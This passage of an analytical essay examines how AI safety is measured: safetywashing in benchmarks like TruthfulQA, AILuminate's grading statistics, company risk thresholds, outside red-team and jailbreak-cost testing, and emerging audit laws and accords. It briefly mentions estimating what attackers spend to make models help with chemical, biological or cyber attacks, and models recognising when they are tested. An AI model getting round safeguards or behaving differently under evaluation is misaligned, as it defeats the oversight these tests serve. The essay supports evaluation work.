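TruthfulQA scores had an 81.2% correlation with capability, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA behaved much like another capability test. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and call the gain progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

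The choice of formula alone can cause the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, penalises both poor calibration and low accuracy. For a yes-or-no task on which a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability a, the score is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

and lower is better. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.0025 + 0.0475, or 0.05. A model that is right 70% of the time and claims 70% scores 0 + 0.21. The first model wins even though only the second reports its confidence correctly. Across the models, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, but a measure based only on the first term correlated at just 20.1%.

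A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A hospital benefits when a model makes fewer false statements, even if the improvement comes from a bigger model rather than from safety research. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because random numbers would have a correlation of about zero. They treated anything below 40% as low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1% to 68%.

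The figures are also out of date, because the sample ran from very small models to the larger open ones of early 2024. Ren later led work on MASK, a 2025 benchmark designed to separate a model's honesty from its accuracy. The general recommendation, that a new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability, takes little effort to follow and would still help readers.

### AILuminate

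The consortium MLCommons keeps AILuminate, probably the closest thing to a standard safety benchmark. It tests chat systems with prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers in 12 categories. The paper *AILuminate* lists them as violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, privacy, intellectual property, hate, defamation, sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal guidance.

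According to MLCommons, the safety test has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Developers can practise on 12,000 of them, while the other 12,000 stay private for the official test. A group of specially tuned AI models classifies which answers break the rules. Version 1.0 covers only single exchanges, so it can't detect harms that develop over a long conversation.

Most of the grades are relative to a reference model, which MLCommons makes by combining the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the test. A system is Good if its rate of rule-breaking answers is between half and one and a half times the reference rate. It is Very Good if its rate is lower than that, Fair if its rate is higher but no more than three times the reference rate, and Poor if its rate is higher still. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of answers, a system that does so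 in 2.5% is Good. If MLCommons later adopted a reference with a rate of 1%, the same system would be only Fair, so a grade needs a version number. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also warns that Good doesn't mean free of risk.

Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed standard, which requires that fewer than 0.1% of answers break the rules. A system with 11 violations on 12,000 prompts would qualify, but its true rate could be about 0.15%. The upper bound on the true rate would fall below 0.1% only with six or fewer violations. Evidence for individual categories is weaker. If the private prompts are divided equally, each category has 1,000, and a system with no violations in one category could still have a true rate of 0.3% there. If graders wrongly flag one safe answer in 1,000, a flawless system will be marked as having about 12 violations and will probably lose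 the top grade about half the time.

MLCommons publishes named results for public systems in English and French. Its separate benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks is still a draft, at version 0.5. For that benchmark, MLCommons mainly tests open-weight models and withholds their names. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested across the family of benchmarks.

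Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, while reporting on tests of responsible behaviour is sparse. AILuminate could provide a common score for ordinary chatbot harms, but few developers yet feel obliged to publish one.

### Each company's own danger line

Developers rely on their own thresholds for the most severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Roughly, a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open new routes. Anthropic's labels CB-1 and CB-2 apply only to chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones.

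For biological weapons, Anthropic's and OpenAI's pairs of levels both separate familiar dangers from new ones. The levels describe possible consequences in the world, and neither company defines them by a score on a test that the other also uses. Each company chooses its own tests, experts and budget, then makes a judgement. Anthropic's CB levels also can't be compared with OpenAI's levels for cyberattacks, because they cover a different danger.

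Two companies could run the same test, get the same result, and reach opposite conclusions. If a model succeeds in 5 of 50 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. With a threshold of 20%, a company that acts unless it can rule out a rate that high would declare the threshold crossed, while one that waits for evidence of a higher rate would not. A rival therefore learns little from the claim "below the threshold" unless it also knows which tests the company ran and how it handles uncertainty.

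### Tests across several companies

A single tester can remove some of these differences. UK AISI runs models from several developers through *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where models can attempt attacks without harming anyone. If every model has the same network, tools and budget, readers can compare how far each one gets. A developer can still object that the network is easier to attack than a real company's, especially if nobody is defending it, but that objection also applies to its rivals' results.

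An outside body can also test safeguards in this way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. The group estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each model to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A cost estimate is useful because it doesn't imply that a safeguard is unbreakable. However, it is only an upper limit, since a cleverer attacker might find a cheaper method, and the cost will fall as techniques spread.

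The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from risk assessment to governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* explains that the final grades are averages of the judgements of seven experts, who read public documents, benchmark results and companies' answers to a survey. The grades can show which company has made better preparations, but companies graded on the same index may still have benchmark results from different tests.

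Governments have started to agree on methods for evaluating AI. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its members include Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The members met in Seoul in 2026, and their next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents.

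The July guide leaves evaluators to decide what they want to measure, survey the public benchmarks and pick suitable ones. Scoring should be the same for every model under comparison, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Like NIST's draft guide, the July guide can't by itself make two institutes' results comparable, but it would make differences easier to explain because both institutes would record their settings and keep full logs.

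There are good reasons not to publish everything about a safety test. Canada's institute, in work that UK AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous biological or cyber material and details of successful attacks. This policy would limit outsiders' ability to check the results of a safety test more than those of a mathematics test. Rival governments would have to let each other's experts inspect the material privately or trust whoever ran the test.

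### What laws and accords demand

Recent rules mostly ask for good procedures or outside checks, and none of them appears to name a test that every developer must run.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. According to the Network's guide, the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is correct for the test conditions), external validity (it holds outside them) and reproducibility. These requirements are sensible, but two developers can meet them with different tests.

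American states have concentrated on disclosure and audits. Tam reports in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. Several bills in Congress would require audits or tests before release, but none had become law.

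As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither approach settles which test the auditors should use. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California also published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, on 18 November 2026.

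In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms, checking safety procedures and legal compliance. Accountants can compare companies that follow shared rules on what counts as income, but AI auditors have no equivalent rule on what counts as a successful attack. If one developer promises to delay a model that succeeds at 10% of dangerous tasks and another sets the limit at 50%, both can keep their promises and pass an audit, although their models may pose very different risks.

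The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntarily, has the same gap. It specifies neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

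Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who may do the assessment or what independence requires. She runs an audit firm that sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring her firm business. But her criticism is sound, because a company could choose a narrow audit and advertise it in the same terms as a rival's thorough one.

The signatories have since accepted deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement issued after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. By 31 December they are to announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models' alignment, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal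 controls. The quoted passages don't mention a common test.

The US government could supply one, but its role is unsettled. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The US institute that belongs to the international network has changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the institute's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

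The companies could still write a shared test into their January standards. They might agree that one institute will run the same attacks on every new model at the same budget, and publish the number of attempts and successes along with any sign that the model recognised the test. A rival could then accept "no successes in 1,000 attempts at this budget" without accepting that the model is safe.
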